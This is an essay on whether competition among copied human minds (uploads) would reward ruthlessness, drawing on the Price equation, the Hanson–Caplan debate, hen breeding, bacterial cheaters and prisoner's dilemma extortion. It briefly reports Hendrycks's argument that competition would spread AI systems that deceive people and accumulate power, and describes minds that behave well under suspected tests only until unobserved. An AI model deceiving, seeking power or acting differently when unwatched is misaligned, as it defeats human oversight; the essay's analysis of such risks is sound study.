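Perry Metzger compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to trying to get rid of gravitation. He argued that there will be selection pressure as long as resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes him in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) and answers that people should ask how much selection there is. According to the LessWrong wiki's summary of the essay, large changes require more than the three basic conditions for natural selection. The link between a trait and fitness must also be strong and last for many generations, new variation must keep appearing, and births must be frequent enough to replace a good part of the population.

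Uploads could easily reproduce often, but it is less certain that they would generate new variation, because perfect copying produces none. Frank's later paper *The Price Equation Program* notes that if traits do not change between predecessor and descendant, the covariance between fitness and the trait accounts for all the change in the trait's average. Gardner, following Price, expresses this covariance as the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of a line relating fitness to the trait. Selection on the trait therefore stops when the variance reaches zero, however steep the slope is.

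Exact copying also uses up the variance it starts with, so each further round changes the population less. In the two-type model, when the eager make up a share *p* of the population, the speed of change is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.25 when the two types are equally common and 0.0099 when the eager reach 99%, so change is then about 25 times slower. If a single lineage replaces all the others, the average upload is only as eager as that lineage's original.

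Yudkowsky's essay includes an extreme case of this. The Foresight Institute had proposed encrypting the building instructions of self-copying nanodevices so that flipping a single bit would scramble all of them. Errors would then produce broken devices rather than working variants. Bostrom's simpler precaution for uploads is to check several times that a copy is identical to its source before running it. This keeps copying errors from creating new variants, but any originals that were eager to copy themselves would still multiply.

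### How extreme could the best original be?

If selection can only favour some of the originals over others, the number of people first scanned matters. Suppose that willingness to copy oneself follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that fits traits such as height. Most people are within one standard deviation of the mean, but the most willing person in a larger group will usually be further above it. By the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024), which covers groups of up to a hundred million, the most willing of *n* people is on average about (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the mean.

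The best of thirty people picked at random would be expected to score about 2 standard deviations above average. For a thousand people the figure is about 3.2, and for a million about 4.9. The methods in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* give about 6.1 for a billion and 6.45 for ten billion, which is more people than are alive today. On an IQ-style scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of a thousand, a million and a billion would score about 149, 173 and 191.

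Scanning more people therefore raises the maximum, but each thousandfold increase adds less than the last. Going from a thousand people to a million adds about 1.6 standard deviations, and going from a million to a billion adds about 1.2. These figures only illustrate the effect of pool size, because nobody has measured how willing people are to copy themselves, and the extremes of the real distribution might look nothing like a bell curve.

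Among a billion people, the one most willing to copy themselves would probably not be the ablest or the most ruthless. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that when two traits are imperfectly correlated, the person who is highest on one is rarely the highest on the other, and that the larger the group, the less likely one person is to be highest on both.

However, a weak correlation can matter when selection picks out someone so extreme. If eagerness to copy and unkindness had a correlation of 0.2, the most eager person in a million would on average be 0.2 × 4.9, or about 1 standard deviation, less kind than the mean, which is less kind than about 83% of people. With a correlation of −0.2, that person would on average be kinder than about 83% of people, and with no correlation, they would on average be as kind as anyone else.

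### Where new variants would come from

Bostrom lists several ways new variants could appear even if every copy started out perfect. An upload might change in character as it matured, or encounter a persuasive new idea. Adding or strengthening mental abilities, or combining parts of different minds, could have unpredicted effects. He doubts anyone could prevent all of this without creating a static society that forbade people to experiment with their own lives.

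Editing could produce variation much faster than experience does. A firm could make small changes to thousands of copies of a good worker, test them all and keep the most productive. Each round could start from the best copy of the previous one, so the number of originals would no longer limit how far selection could go. Because the tests would measure output, changes in the workers' values could build up unnoticed.

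A successful new variant would still begin as a single copy, but a large population would not slow its spread much. With the growth rates from the first example, a variant needs 40 months to reach half of a population that starts at a million, and about 80 months if the population starts at a trillion. The larger population would also produce more variants. If one upload in a billion began copying itself without limit in a given month, about a thousand would do so in a population of a trillion.

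New variants need not be worse than old ones, since people can become kinder as they learn or grow older. Bostrom discusses uploads who still care about things like love, art and play, whose numbers will hold up only if at least as many uploads acquire those tastes as lose them. The same is true of kindness. If one kind upload in a thousand turned unkind in each generation and none turned back, the share of kind uploads would halve in about 690 generations, even if unkind uploads multiplied no faster than kind ones.

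Selection could limit this loss or make it worse. If kindness raised growth by 1% per generation, the population would settle at about 90% kind, where new unkind uploads would add to the unkind share as fast as slower growth reduced it. If kindness instead lowered growth by 1%, and one unkind upload in a thousand turned kind each generation while no kind ones turned unkind, kind uploads would persist at about 10% of the population.

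## Does competition among copies reward ruthlessness or industriousness?

How uploads get the hardware for more copies largely determines whether kind lineages grow 1% faster or 1% slower than unkind ones. A lineage could earn hardware from an employer, gain it by investing, win it through politics, steal it, or claim some that nobody owns. Someone who is good at one of these may be very bad at another.

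Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition tends to favour selfishness. His argument is about AI, but it relies on conditions for natural selection that uploads would also meet. He expects companies and armies under pressure from rivals to keep adopting whichever AI systems serve them best, which would spread systems that deceive people and accumulate power. Animals sometimes evolve to help their relatives or to trade favours. Hendrycks doubts that either tendency would protect humans, because we aren't related to AIs and would have little to offer them once they became much more capable than us.

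The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answer him in *The Selfish Machine?*. They compare users choosing among AI systems to people domesticating animals. Dogs competed to breed, as wolves do, but people influenced which dogs bred and mostly preferred tame ones. Users can likewise look ahead and choose obedient, unaggressive AI, even in a fiercely competitive market. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI could become very dangerous if it went feral and reproduced without supervision.

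Uploads would resemble domestic animals in some parts of their economy and feral ones in others.

| Arena | Who decides which lineages grow | What they reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hired labour | Employers and clients | Good, reliable work at a low price |
| Investment | Lenders at first, then the market | Repayment, patience and sound judgement |
| Politics | Voters, allies and officials | Useful support, or the appearance of it |
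| Theft and war | Nobody, though victims can resist | Force, stealth and strong defences |
| Unclaimed resources | Nobody | Arriving early and reinvesting everything |

Employers and lenders can choose decent people, but they may not always want to. Dog breeders, similarly, have bred some dogs to fight and others to be lapdogs.

### Whom employers would copy

In *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy run by uploads, Hanson (2016) expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive lineages. Their members would be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He expects them to work perhaps 12 hours a day and to be smart, determined, conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable, because productive people tend to have these traits. Psychologists use "agreeable" to mean considerate and cooperative, which is close to the opposite of ruthless.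 Most uploads would have 50 or more years of experience, since Hanson thinks productivity would peak around then. He expects older minds to lie less and commit fewer crimes.

These traits come from research on present-day workers, but employers who could choose among millions of people would pick very unusual ones. As with eagerness to copy, even a weak link between agreeableness and productivity would matter when selection is this extreme. If agreeableness is a handicap in the most competitive jobs, selection would favour nasty people.

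Hanson also expects uploads to behave like people who gain and keep power today, which includes promoting themselves more, flattering their bosses and criticising them less. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a reply to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, he observes that workers who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and play office politics. An employer who can't tell who did the work may copy someone who only took credit for it.

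Copying would let an employer run the same worker in a hundred different teams and see whether the other members did better or worse than usual. Hanson expects uploads to agree to occasional tests in simulations that they can't distinguish from reality, so an employer could find out what a worker does when left alone with the firm's money. He thinks uploads in any unusual situation would suspect a test and behave especially well. That suspicion would restrain a dishonest upload only until it was sure that nobody was testing it, or that nobody could punish it afterwards.

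### Would employers prefer docile slaves?

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, thought this portrait left out the most obvious candidates. In a June 2016 review, he asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. He expected selection for docility to be so heavy that uploads would pose no serious threat to mankind, even in the long run. In a later post that month, he added that any forecast depends on which people get emulated, and that no standard academic theory covers this.

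In July, Caplan argued that most people would not see uploads as human, and that uploads would not be human under the law either. Biological humans would at first control whose brains they copied and how the copies lived, and he reasoned that if neither morality nor law stopped them, they would keep slaves out of self-interest. An owner could give a few dozen copies of a worker life-or-death incentives, see how much they achieved, and then threaten every other copy with terrible pain if it did less.

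Slave-owners often offered rewards as well as threats. Caplan's explanation is that owners didn't know what each slave could do. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have had to kill nine slaves in ten. Owners of copies would know much better what to demand. Caplan argues that they would still prefer docile workers, because they wouldn't have to spend anything on frightening them.

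Hanson, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, concedes that uploads might be somewhat more submissive than workers today, but says that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour. Caplan objects that the research behind this claim concerns workers who are free to quit. He cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and produced a bomb quickly.

In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson then reviewed the economics of slavery. He found that owners tended to allow slaves more discretion, and sometimes an income, in complex jobs where motivation mattered. He found no data on whether buyers paid more for docile slaves. In personality research, docility correlates with agreeableness, which helps in most jobs, but it correlates more strongly with neuroticism, which makes people less productive. Hanson also says slaves were usually a minority, about 10% of the population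 in both the Roman Empire and the American South. The Southern figure is too low, since the 1860 census counted roughly a third of the region's people as slaves.

*The Age of Em* gives another reason to doubt that slavery would spread: low wages would remove most of the profit. Suppose an upload costs 10 a year to run. If free workers earn 11, an owner gains at most 1 a year from each slave, and guards or lost output from sullen work could easily cost more than that. But Hanson expects wages to fall only to within about four times the cost of the hardware. If free workers earned 40, an owner could keep up to 30 a year from each slave, which would easily cover the cost of guards.

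The first uploads might be hard to enslave for a different reason. Hanson points out in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the people scanned would either be volunteers who expected decent treatment or die against their will. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's July post, doubts that human owners could keep up with their slaves. Three or four years might pass for the slaves between an owner's daily checks. The owner would need upload managers to watch them, and McCluskey expects those managers to sympathise with their workers much as human managers do.

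Caplan's best evidence for terror is a single weapons programme, and Hanson's evidence against it comes largely from free workers, so their exchange doesn't settle how many uploads would be slaves. They come closer to agreeing about character, since both expect employers to want workers who keep their promises or follow orders, and neither expects employers to copy predators. The ruthless people in Caplan's future are the owners. If some owners were uploads too, 99% of uploads might be meek while the few in power were ruthless.

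### A reputation shared by every copy

Hanson expects uploads to trust their own lineages more than people today trust their families or even an identical twin. Lineages would therefore borrow, negotiate and answer for damage as units. A client cheated by one copy would distrust the others, as would a lender after one copy defaulted.

This can make cheating very expensive. Suppose a copy can steal 100 from a client, with a one-in-ten chance of being caught. If the thief alone would then lose 200 in future business, her expected loss is only 20, so the theft pays. But if getting caught would also cost each of her 10,000 fellow copies 1, because clients would trust them less, the lineage's total expected loss rises by 1,000 to 1,020.

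The thief might not care what happens to the rest of her lineage, in which case the lineage would have to watch its members. It might also try to limit how much they had to answer for one another. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, notes that investors can do better with shares in two companies than in a merger of the two, because bankruptcy law protects each company from the other's losses. A lineage that split into separate firms for this reason would lose less when one of them committed fraud, so it would have less reason to prevent fraud.

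A good reputation also loses its value when the business it brings is about to end. Suppose each copy in a lineage could either steal 100 or earn 200 from honest work over the years ahead. The copies do better to stay honest. But if cheaper AI is about to take over their trade and those future earnings fall to 50, the whole lineage would gain by stealing all at once and disappearing, provided the courts couldn't recover the money.

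Even a perfect reputation with clients protects only the clients. Everyone wants a lawyer who won't cheat them, but some people would pay extra for one who would cheat their opponents. An upload could keep every agreement it made and still do a great deal of harm on an employer's behalf.

### Politics and hidden rule-breaking

In politics, an upload gains by winning support, which it can do by being useful or by lying convincingly. Hanson suggests in *The Age of Em* that shifting coalitions of lineages may dominate the politics of firms and cities, with high lobbying costs. He also expects favouritism within lineages to cause more trouble than favouritism within families does now. Elsewhere, he predicts that societies of uploads would be wary of lineages whose members cooperate too strongly with one another.

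Our forager ancestors had norms against hitting, threatening, bragging and forming factions. In a post about good and evil, Hanson argues that they got smarter mostly by learning to look as if they served the whole group while they conspired with allies against their rivals. If he is right, an upload society that punished ruthlessness would partly select for people who could hide it.

Hanson offers this as a sweeping sketch of history, with little evidence. He also uses "evil" so loosely that it includes capitalism, which he wants to run most things. One reader asked why psychopaths are so rare if evil traits are more adaptive. A possible answer is that cheats prosper only while most people are honest and can be exploited. Hanson's forager would also have had to behave well much of the time, or nobody would have trusted him.

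Uploads would have better ways of catching schemers than foragers had. Hanson thinks they could read the surface of one another's minds, keep recordings of their lives, and use archived copies to find out what someone had known or intended. A police officer could send a copy of herself to search private files, and the copy would report only the crimes it found and then accept deletion. The same methods would also help a ruling coalition find its critics.

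### When backups make fighting cheap

Hanson is unsure whether uploads would fight more than we do. They would be poorer, which suggests more war, but also older, which suggests less. They wouldn't need to fear death, though they would still fear war's destruction. A simple biological model gives some idea of how much the fear of death might matter.

The hawk-dove game grew out of work that John Maynard Smith and George Price, who also devised the Price equation, published in 1973. Two individuals meet over a prize worth *V*. Hawks always fight for it. Doves share it with other doves and give way to hawks. When two hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning the prize or paying a cost *C* for losing, so the average payoffs are:

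| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk gets | (*V* − *C*)/2 | *V* |
| A dove gets | 0 | *V*/2 |

Payoffs stand for extra copies, so whichever type gets more on average becomes more common. If a share *p* of the population are hawks and everyone meets at random, a hawk averages *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V* and a dove averages (1 − *p*)*V*/2. As long as the loss from a defeat is larger than the prize (*C* > *V*), the two averages are equal when *p* = *V*/*C*. The hawks' share falls when it is above that level, because they fight each other too often, and rises when it is below, because they meet plenty of doves who give up the prize.

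If the prize is worth 20 points and losing a fight takes away 100, 20% of the population will be hawks and everyone will average 8 points. Suppose backups then reduce the loss to 25, because losing a fight no longer means death. The share of hawks rises to 80%, and the average falls to 2. Everyone is worse off, even though each defeat does less harm, because there are so many more fights. If the loss fell below 20, everyone would end up a hawk.

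However, losing a fight could be worse than death for some uploads, even if they have backups. A captor could run a stolen copy as a slave or torture it for its secrets, and Hanson expects most uploads to fear this.

The model also leaves out retaliators, a third type who would fight hawks but share peacefully with everyone else. A lone hawk among retaliators has to fight every time, averaging −40 when losing costs 100 and −2.5 when losing costs 25. The retaliators average 10, so hawks can't spread, even with backups. But doves do just as well as retaliators when there are no hawks, so they could become common by chance. Hawks can return once doves make up more than *C*/(*V* + *C*) of the population, which is 83% when losing costs 100 but only 56% when it costs 25. A peaceful society with backups would therefore have to take more care that enough of its members remained willing to defend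 themselves.

The model also makes the unrealistic assumption that meetings are random. Copies of one hawk might recognise each other and share like doves while attacking everyone else. Such a lineage would never be harmed by fighting itself, and if all its opponents were doves it would take over completely, however harmful it was to lose a fight. But the model also leaves out police, courts and alliances, any of which could make attacking people a poor way to grow.

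### When rivals learn to cooperate

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a December 2025 talk at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego that kindness came out of competition. He was asking whether human values could survive among trillions of competing AIs. People who form a group become much stronger than people who fight one another, so he thinks competition favoured affection and friendship, along with the anger that leads us to punish cheats. Our ancestors acquired these feelings while living close to subsistence, so poverty and competition alone would not strip them from uploads.

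Millidge also doubts that a single type would replace all the others. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet a huge number of kinds coexist. When one kind becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. For a related reason, hawks lose their advantage as they become common. This is better evidence for variety than for kindness, since a varied ecosystem can support many parasites. Cooperation within a group can also make the group more dangerous to its neighbours, and Hanson thinks war drove much of the cultural change of the farming era.

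Millidge argues that competition produces cooperation only under certain conditions. Both sides must be able to gain from dealing with each other, and they need to communicate and remember how others have behaved. They must also be unable to calculate exactly when a betrayal would benefit them, or they would have no use for general rules such as not stealing. Uploads seem more likely than advanced AI to meet this last condition, since they would still have human minds. They would also have excellent records of past behaviour. Lineages with different skills should gain from trade, but there might be less goodwill once all the hardware was in use and each new copy needed somebody else's machine.

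Millidge's remaining condition, that many individuals have roughly equal power, is more doubtful. A lineage with a billion copies might not care what a lineage with a dozen thought of it. But Millidge points out that being more powerful than any single rival is far from being more powerful than all rivals combined. Small lineages could still unite against a large one if they noticed the danger in time.

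Biological humans would add little strength to such an alliance. Hanson hopes that uploads would treat them like retirees, whom we rarely rob even though we could, partly because robbing them would threaten the laws and financial system that everyone relies on. Caplan replied in his review that even a small risk would add up quickly, because uploads would live so fast. If each generation of uploads had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and about a hundred generations passed in a human year, the chance for that year would be roughly 40%. The two men debated in October 2016, and Caplan reported that Hanson put the chance of uploads exterminating mankind within a year at 30%. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%. Neither figure rests on data, but both men evidently thought that uploads who were honest with one another might still turn on outsiders.

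### Resources that nobody owns

In the race for unclaimed resources that concerns Bostrom, lineages would succeed by setting out early and using whatever they found to make more copies and ships. They wouldn't have to be cruel, because there would be nobody to harm in the places they reached.

Hanson expects most fast uploads to stay at home. At a thousand times human speed, a six-month voyage would feel like 500 years. A lineage willing to run slowly or switch itself off during the voyage could avoid the boredom but would miss centuries of change at home. The settlers would probably be patient people who didn't mind leaving their friends behind.

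Conflict would become more likely when two expanding lineages wanted the same asteroid. They might never have met before, the nearest court could be hours away even by radio, and news of an attack might never reach anyone whose opinion mattered. A lineage that had used all its resources to make copies would be an easy target for one that had set some aside for weapons. In the introduction to *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects that vast distances will eventually split civilisation into many local cultures. A lineage's reputation among its clients on Earth might then do little to help its copies at the frontier. Since nearly all the matter and energy in the solar system lies beyond the Earth, the traits that succeed there could eventually matter more than those employers prefer.

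## What do experiments and studies of people show about whether ruthlessness pays?

Researchers have watched selection act on hens, bacteria and computer programs, and psychologists have followed students through their careers to see who gained power. Nobody can run an economy of uploads, so this evidence is indirect. The hen experiments are the closest match to an employer deciding whom to copy, because breeders have tried judging each bird by her own output and by her whole cage's output.

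### Choosing hens by the cage

Hens crowded into a cage peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began trying to reduce this pecking through breeding, starting with a line of White Leghorns (Muir 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*). He housed the daughters of each cock together, then kept or rejected the family as a whole. Each cage held nine birds, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*.

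In the second generation, 68% of the hens died within a year. By the sixth generation only 8.8% did, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens that had a cage to themselves. Average survival rose from 169 days to 348. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. Annual eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, mostly because the hens lived about twice as long; they laid only about 30% more per day.

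Muir kept his unselected hens in single cages, so they don't show how unselected hens would have fared in crowded ones. Better care could in principle explain part of the fall in deaths, but it can't easily explain why hens did worse when he and a colleague started from the same stock and bred from the best individual layers instead. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, report that these hens survived less well than before, pecked out one another's feathers and laid fewer eggs a year. The hens selected by whole cages had nearly perfect plumage. Commercial breeding had a similar side effect. According to the USDA Agricultural Research Service, more than 20 years of selection raised egg production in one commercial line, while deaths from aggression and cannibalism among birds with untrimmed beaks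 rose about tenfold.

A caged bird can benefit at its cagemates' expense, and Muir and his colleagues estimated the size of this effect in quail. They kept 16 birds to a cage on a fixed daily ration and weighed them at 43 days. They estimated that genes that added a gram to a bird's own weight reduced the weight of each of its 15 cagemates by about 0.05 grams, or about 0.7 grams in total. Breeding from birds with the best genes for their own growth would therefore waste nearly three-quarters of the gain.

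The team then selected quail for weight in two ways. In one line, families shared a cage, so a bird's rating partly reflected how its relatives treated one another. In the other, each bird lived with birds from other families. The family-caged line gained 1.30 grams per round of breeding, with 6.6% mortality, while the mixed line gained 0.13 grams, with 8.5% mortality. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an earlier quail experiment in which 23 rounds of selection on birds' own growth alone increased deaths without increasing weight.

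An employer who copied the best salesperson in each office could make the same mistake as the egg breeders, if those salespeople succeeded by taking their colleagues' clients. Copying whole offices would avoid this mistake, and would be easier than breeding hens, since the employer could save the state of nine colleagues at once and run as many copies of the group as there was work for. Muir and colleagues note that group selection works best when groups are small and closely related, members rarely move between them, and failed groups leave no survivors. Biologists doubt that these conditions often hold in nature, but an employer of uploads could arrange all of them.

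However, Muir's hens never met hens from other cages, so he bred out aggression towards cagemates without selecting against aggression towards other hens. Teams of uploads chosen for their output might likewise become considerate towards each other but vicious towards competitors. An employer would also need to measure what each team produced, and legal advice is harder to measure than egg production.

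### Selection within teams and between them

The hens show that selection among individuals and selection among groups can pull in opposite directions. The Price equation can be split to show both effects. Imagine teams of equal size, and leave out any change in individual minds. Let *Z* be a team's average kindness and *W* the average number of copies its members leave. The change in the population's average kindness is then

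Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *Z*)/*w̄* + E(Cov(*w*, *z*) within each team)/*w̄*

The first term is positive if kinder teams grow faster. The second is negative if unkind uploads usually outdo their own teammates.

Suppose two firms each have 100 uploads. The first has 80 kind members and 20 unkind ones, and the second has 20 kind and 80 unkind. People in the first firm share information and do good work, so its kind members leave three copies each. Its unkind members benefit from this too, but also take credit for other people's work, and leave 3.5. In the second firm, hardly anyone helps anyone else, so the kind leave one copy each and the unkind 1.5.

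| | Kind share before | Uploads after | Kind share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 80% | 310 | 77% |
| Second firm | 20% | 140 | 14% |
| Both together | 50% | 450 | 58% |

Kindness became less common inside both firms but more common overall, because the kinder firm grew much more. In the equation, the kinder firm's growth adds about 11 percentage points, and competition inside the firms subtracts between three and four.

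The gain would not last if the two firms carried on as they were. Unkind uploads would keep spreading inside each firm until the first was no longer kind enough to outgrow the second. To prevent this, someone would have to keep founding new firms from the kindest teams, or kind uploads would have to keep choosing one another as colleagues. A firm made entirely of copies of one kind person would avoid the problem for longer, since it would have no unkind members until some copy changed.

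Group members don't have to be relatives for this to work. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* describes experiments in which Michael Wade bred flour beetles in randomly assembled groups. He could raise or lower the size of a beetle population by choosing among groups, but not by choosing among individual beetles. However, choosing only whole groups quickly uses up variety. Muir and colleagues calculate that when selecting quail, giving the group's performance about 20% of the weight would bring nearly the best possible gain. An employer who wanted to keep finding better workers might also prefer to weigh both group and individual performance.

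### Cheats that ruin their own population

Bacteria have no equivalent of an employer who can shut down a badly behaved team before it does much damage. The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* survives starvation by cooperating. Tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound, where a small minority turn into spores that can survive until conditions improve. Some mutants produce few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with normal cells, so biologists call them cheaters. According to *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, such cheaters have repeatedly spread quickly in the laboratory, in some cases until the population crashed or died out. In 2003, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer described cheaters that caused their own extinction this way.

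If each cheater left three times as many spores as a normal cell, cheaters would grow from 1% of the population to about 96% in seven rounds of starvation. By then there might be too few normal cells to make a mound. This risk would not slow the cheaters' spread, because in each round a cheater would still leave more spores than a normal cell.

Fraud could spread among uploads in the same way while most were honest, and then destroy the lending that paid for new copies. The collapse would hurt honest uploads too, and they would recover only if some honest groups had kept separate from the fraudulent ones and could expand into the hardware that became available.

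Victims sometimes evolve defences. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes an experiment by Manhes and Velicer in which cheaters continually exploited a cooperative strain of *Myxococcus*, and the cooperators evolved to suppress them, probably with a chemical. In another species, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, cooperators make cyanide, which the cheaters can't break down. According to *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance*, some *Myxococcus* mutants can cheat the strain they directly descend from, but cooperators that have evolved separately are harder to cheat. An upload who turned dishonest might similarly find its fellow copies the easiest targets, because it would know whom they trusted and why.

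Bacteria that cooperate within their own strain can still harm other strains. Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, took nine strains from distant places, all of which formed spores well alone, and starved them in pairs. In most pairings each strain harmed the other, which reduced the total number of spores and sometimes wiped out the whole population. Bacteria that poison other strains tell us little about how human minds would behave, but the result shows that natural selection can produce excellent cooperation within a lineage alongside ruinous conflict between lineages.

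Cheats have also evolved in software. In the early 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. He started it with a program of 80 instructions. Mutations soon produced parasites of 45 instructions, which had lost the code for copying themselves and used their neighbours' code instead. The parasites could be copied faster because they were shorter, but they could not completely replace the hosts they needed to reproduce. Resistant hosts evolved, and so did programs that exploited the parasites.

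Parasites evolved in Tierra without anyone programming them. Uploads are unlikely to become parasites by accident, because a mind is far too complicated to become one by losing half its code, and uploads could check every copy for errors. But an upload lineage could save money in much the same way as Tierra's parasites saved code, by running its copies on hardware that others had paid for. Tierra suggests that such lineages would remain common only while there were enough victims to support them.

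### Extortion and generosity in repeated games

Uploads, unlike bacteria, could threaten and bargain with one another. Game theorists usually study such dealings with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting, but over many rounds players can reward or punish each other's earlier choices.

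The physicists Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a way for one player to extort the other. The extortioner looks only at the previous round. If both players cooperated, she cooperates again with probability 11/13. If she cooperated and he defected, the probability is 1/2, and if she defected and he cooperated, it is 7/26. If both defected, she defects again. These odds guarantee that, in the long run, she gains three times as much above 1 point as he does, whatever he tries:

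*her score* − 1 = 3 × (*his score* − 1)

He does best by cooperating every time, which earns him 1.91 points a round and her 3.73. If he never cooperates, both get 1. Press and Dyson simulated opponents who kept making small changes that raised their own scores, against a player who demanded five times their gain above that 1 point. In every run the opponent ended up cooperating every time, and scored 1.59 points a round to her 3.94.

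An opponent who understood what was happening might refuse, hoping that the player making the demands would lower them. Press and Dyson point out that refusing is useless if that player has fixed her strategy and no longer responds to what the opponent does. An upload could make its threat not to give in more believable than a person can. It could send a copy with fixed demands and restart it from the same saved state before each round of bargaining, so that the copy never learned that anyone had refused.

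However, an extortioner does badly against anyone who won't give in. When two extortioners meet, each tries to gain three times as much as the other, which is possible only if both gain nothing, so they get 1 point each. An extortioner also gets 1 point against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat keeps the two scores equal in the long run, and the extortioner's three-to-one ratio allows equal scores only at 1. Two tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes get 3 each, so a lone extortioner among them would fall behind quickly.

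Extortioners would do better among people who always cooperate, but even there they would not take over. By Press and Dyson's figures, they would settle at four-ninths of the population. Above that share, like hawks in the hawk-dove game, they would meet one another too often to outearn the cooperators. At four-ninths, the average player would earn about 2.5 points a round, down from 3 when everyone cooperates.

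Biologists Stewart and Plotkin looked for the strategies that would win when a whole population evolves. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, use payoffs under which mutual cooperation earns 2 and mutual defection earns 0. They studied what they call generous strategies, which ensure that

2 − *opponent's score* = *χ* × (2 − *generous player's score*)

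where *χ* is between 0 and 1. If *χ* is 0.6 and an opponent takes advantage of her so that she earns only 1, the opponent earns 1.4. The opponent has beaten her, but would have earned 2 by cooperating. In a population of generous players, exploiting others is therefore a way to fall behind.

Players who forgive too much do get exploited. Stewart and Plotkin proved that, when differences in score have only a weak effect on who gets copied, a generous strategy of this kind is safe from replacement if

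*χ* ≥ (*N* + 1)/(2*N* − 1)

where *N* is the number of players. With 100 players, *χ* must be at least 0.51, so a cheat must lose at least about half as much as it costs the generous player. With three players it must be at least 0.8. With two, the condition can't be met, because beating your only rival is then the same as beating everyone.

They also simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players, all of which began with extortion. Players tended to imitate others who scored higher, and over time the populations moved to generosity. When any strategy that remembers only the previous round could appear, populations spent more than 100 times as long near the safe generous strategies as chance would predict. In very small populations, though, extortioners were abundant and generous players were nearly absent.

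For uploads, the relevant number of players may be the number of lineages. If three huge lineages each decided centrally how their copies should treat outsiders, they would behave like three players, even if each had a trillion copies. Extortion would then be more attractive than among a million independent lineages. The result also assumes that the players meet repeatedly. An upload that did one fraudulent job and vanished would never face the consequences that make generosity work.

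Extortioners might do better if they recognised and spared one another. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) reports that this advantage is bound to be short-lived, because opponents evolve to counteract the recognition. The advantage might last longer among uploads, since copies could prove their lineage with a secret key that was hard to fake. But outsiders who could also identify the lineage could refuse to deal with it.

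Extortion can succeed for another reason when two separate populations adapt to each other. In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) found that it does particularly well in this setting and benefits the population that evolves more slowly. The slower side's strategy changes relatively little, so the other side adapts to it. This might help biological humans, who would change far more slowly than uploads, but only while uploads had a reason to keep trading with them and couldn't take what they wanted.

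Extortion does better in experiments with people than in the simulations. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* had volunteers play against computers. The extorting program scored higher than the generous one if the game was long enough and the volunteers knew they were playing a machine. More than half of the extortioners scored above what mutual cooperation would have earned. People may tolerate unfair terms more easily from a machine than from a person, so an upload's victims might resist more than these volunteers did. Extortion also holds out better against resistance when the more competitive player gets a bonus, according to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, so employers who promote the top performer in each team may encourage extortion.

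### Do disagreeable people get ahead?

Disagreeableness is the closest thing to ruthlessness in standard personality tests, and the opposite of the agreeableness that Hanson expects employers to favour. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, tested whether disagreeable people gain power at work. They surveyed 457 people who had taken personality tests as students, on average 14 years earlier, about their influence, control over subordinates and rank. In a second study of 214 other former students, they also collected ratings from 540 coworkers.

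Disagreeable students were no more or less likely to have become powerful than agreeable ones. In the first study, a person who was one standard deviation more disagreeable had on average 0.045 standard deviations more power (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.14). The result held for men and women, in large and small organisations, and in workplaces with a combative culture. Outgoing students did gain more power (coefficient 0.25).

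The coworkers' ratings suggest why. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which went with having more power, but they were also less helpful and generous, which went with having less. The two effects roughly cancelled out. But an employer or a political movement choosing among millions of people to copy might find someone who frightens rivals and also takes good care of allies.

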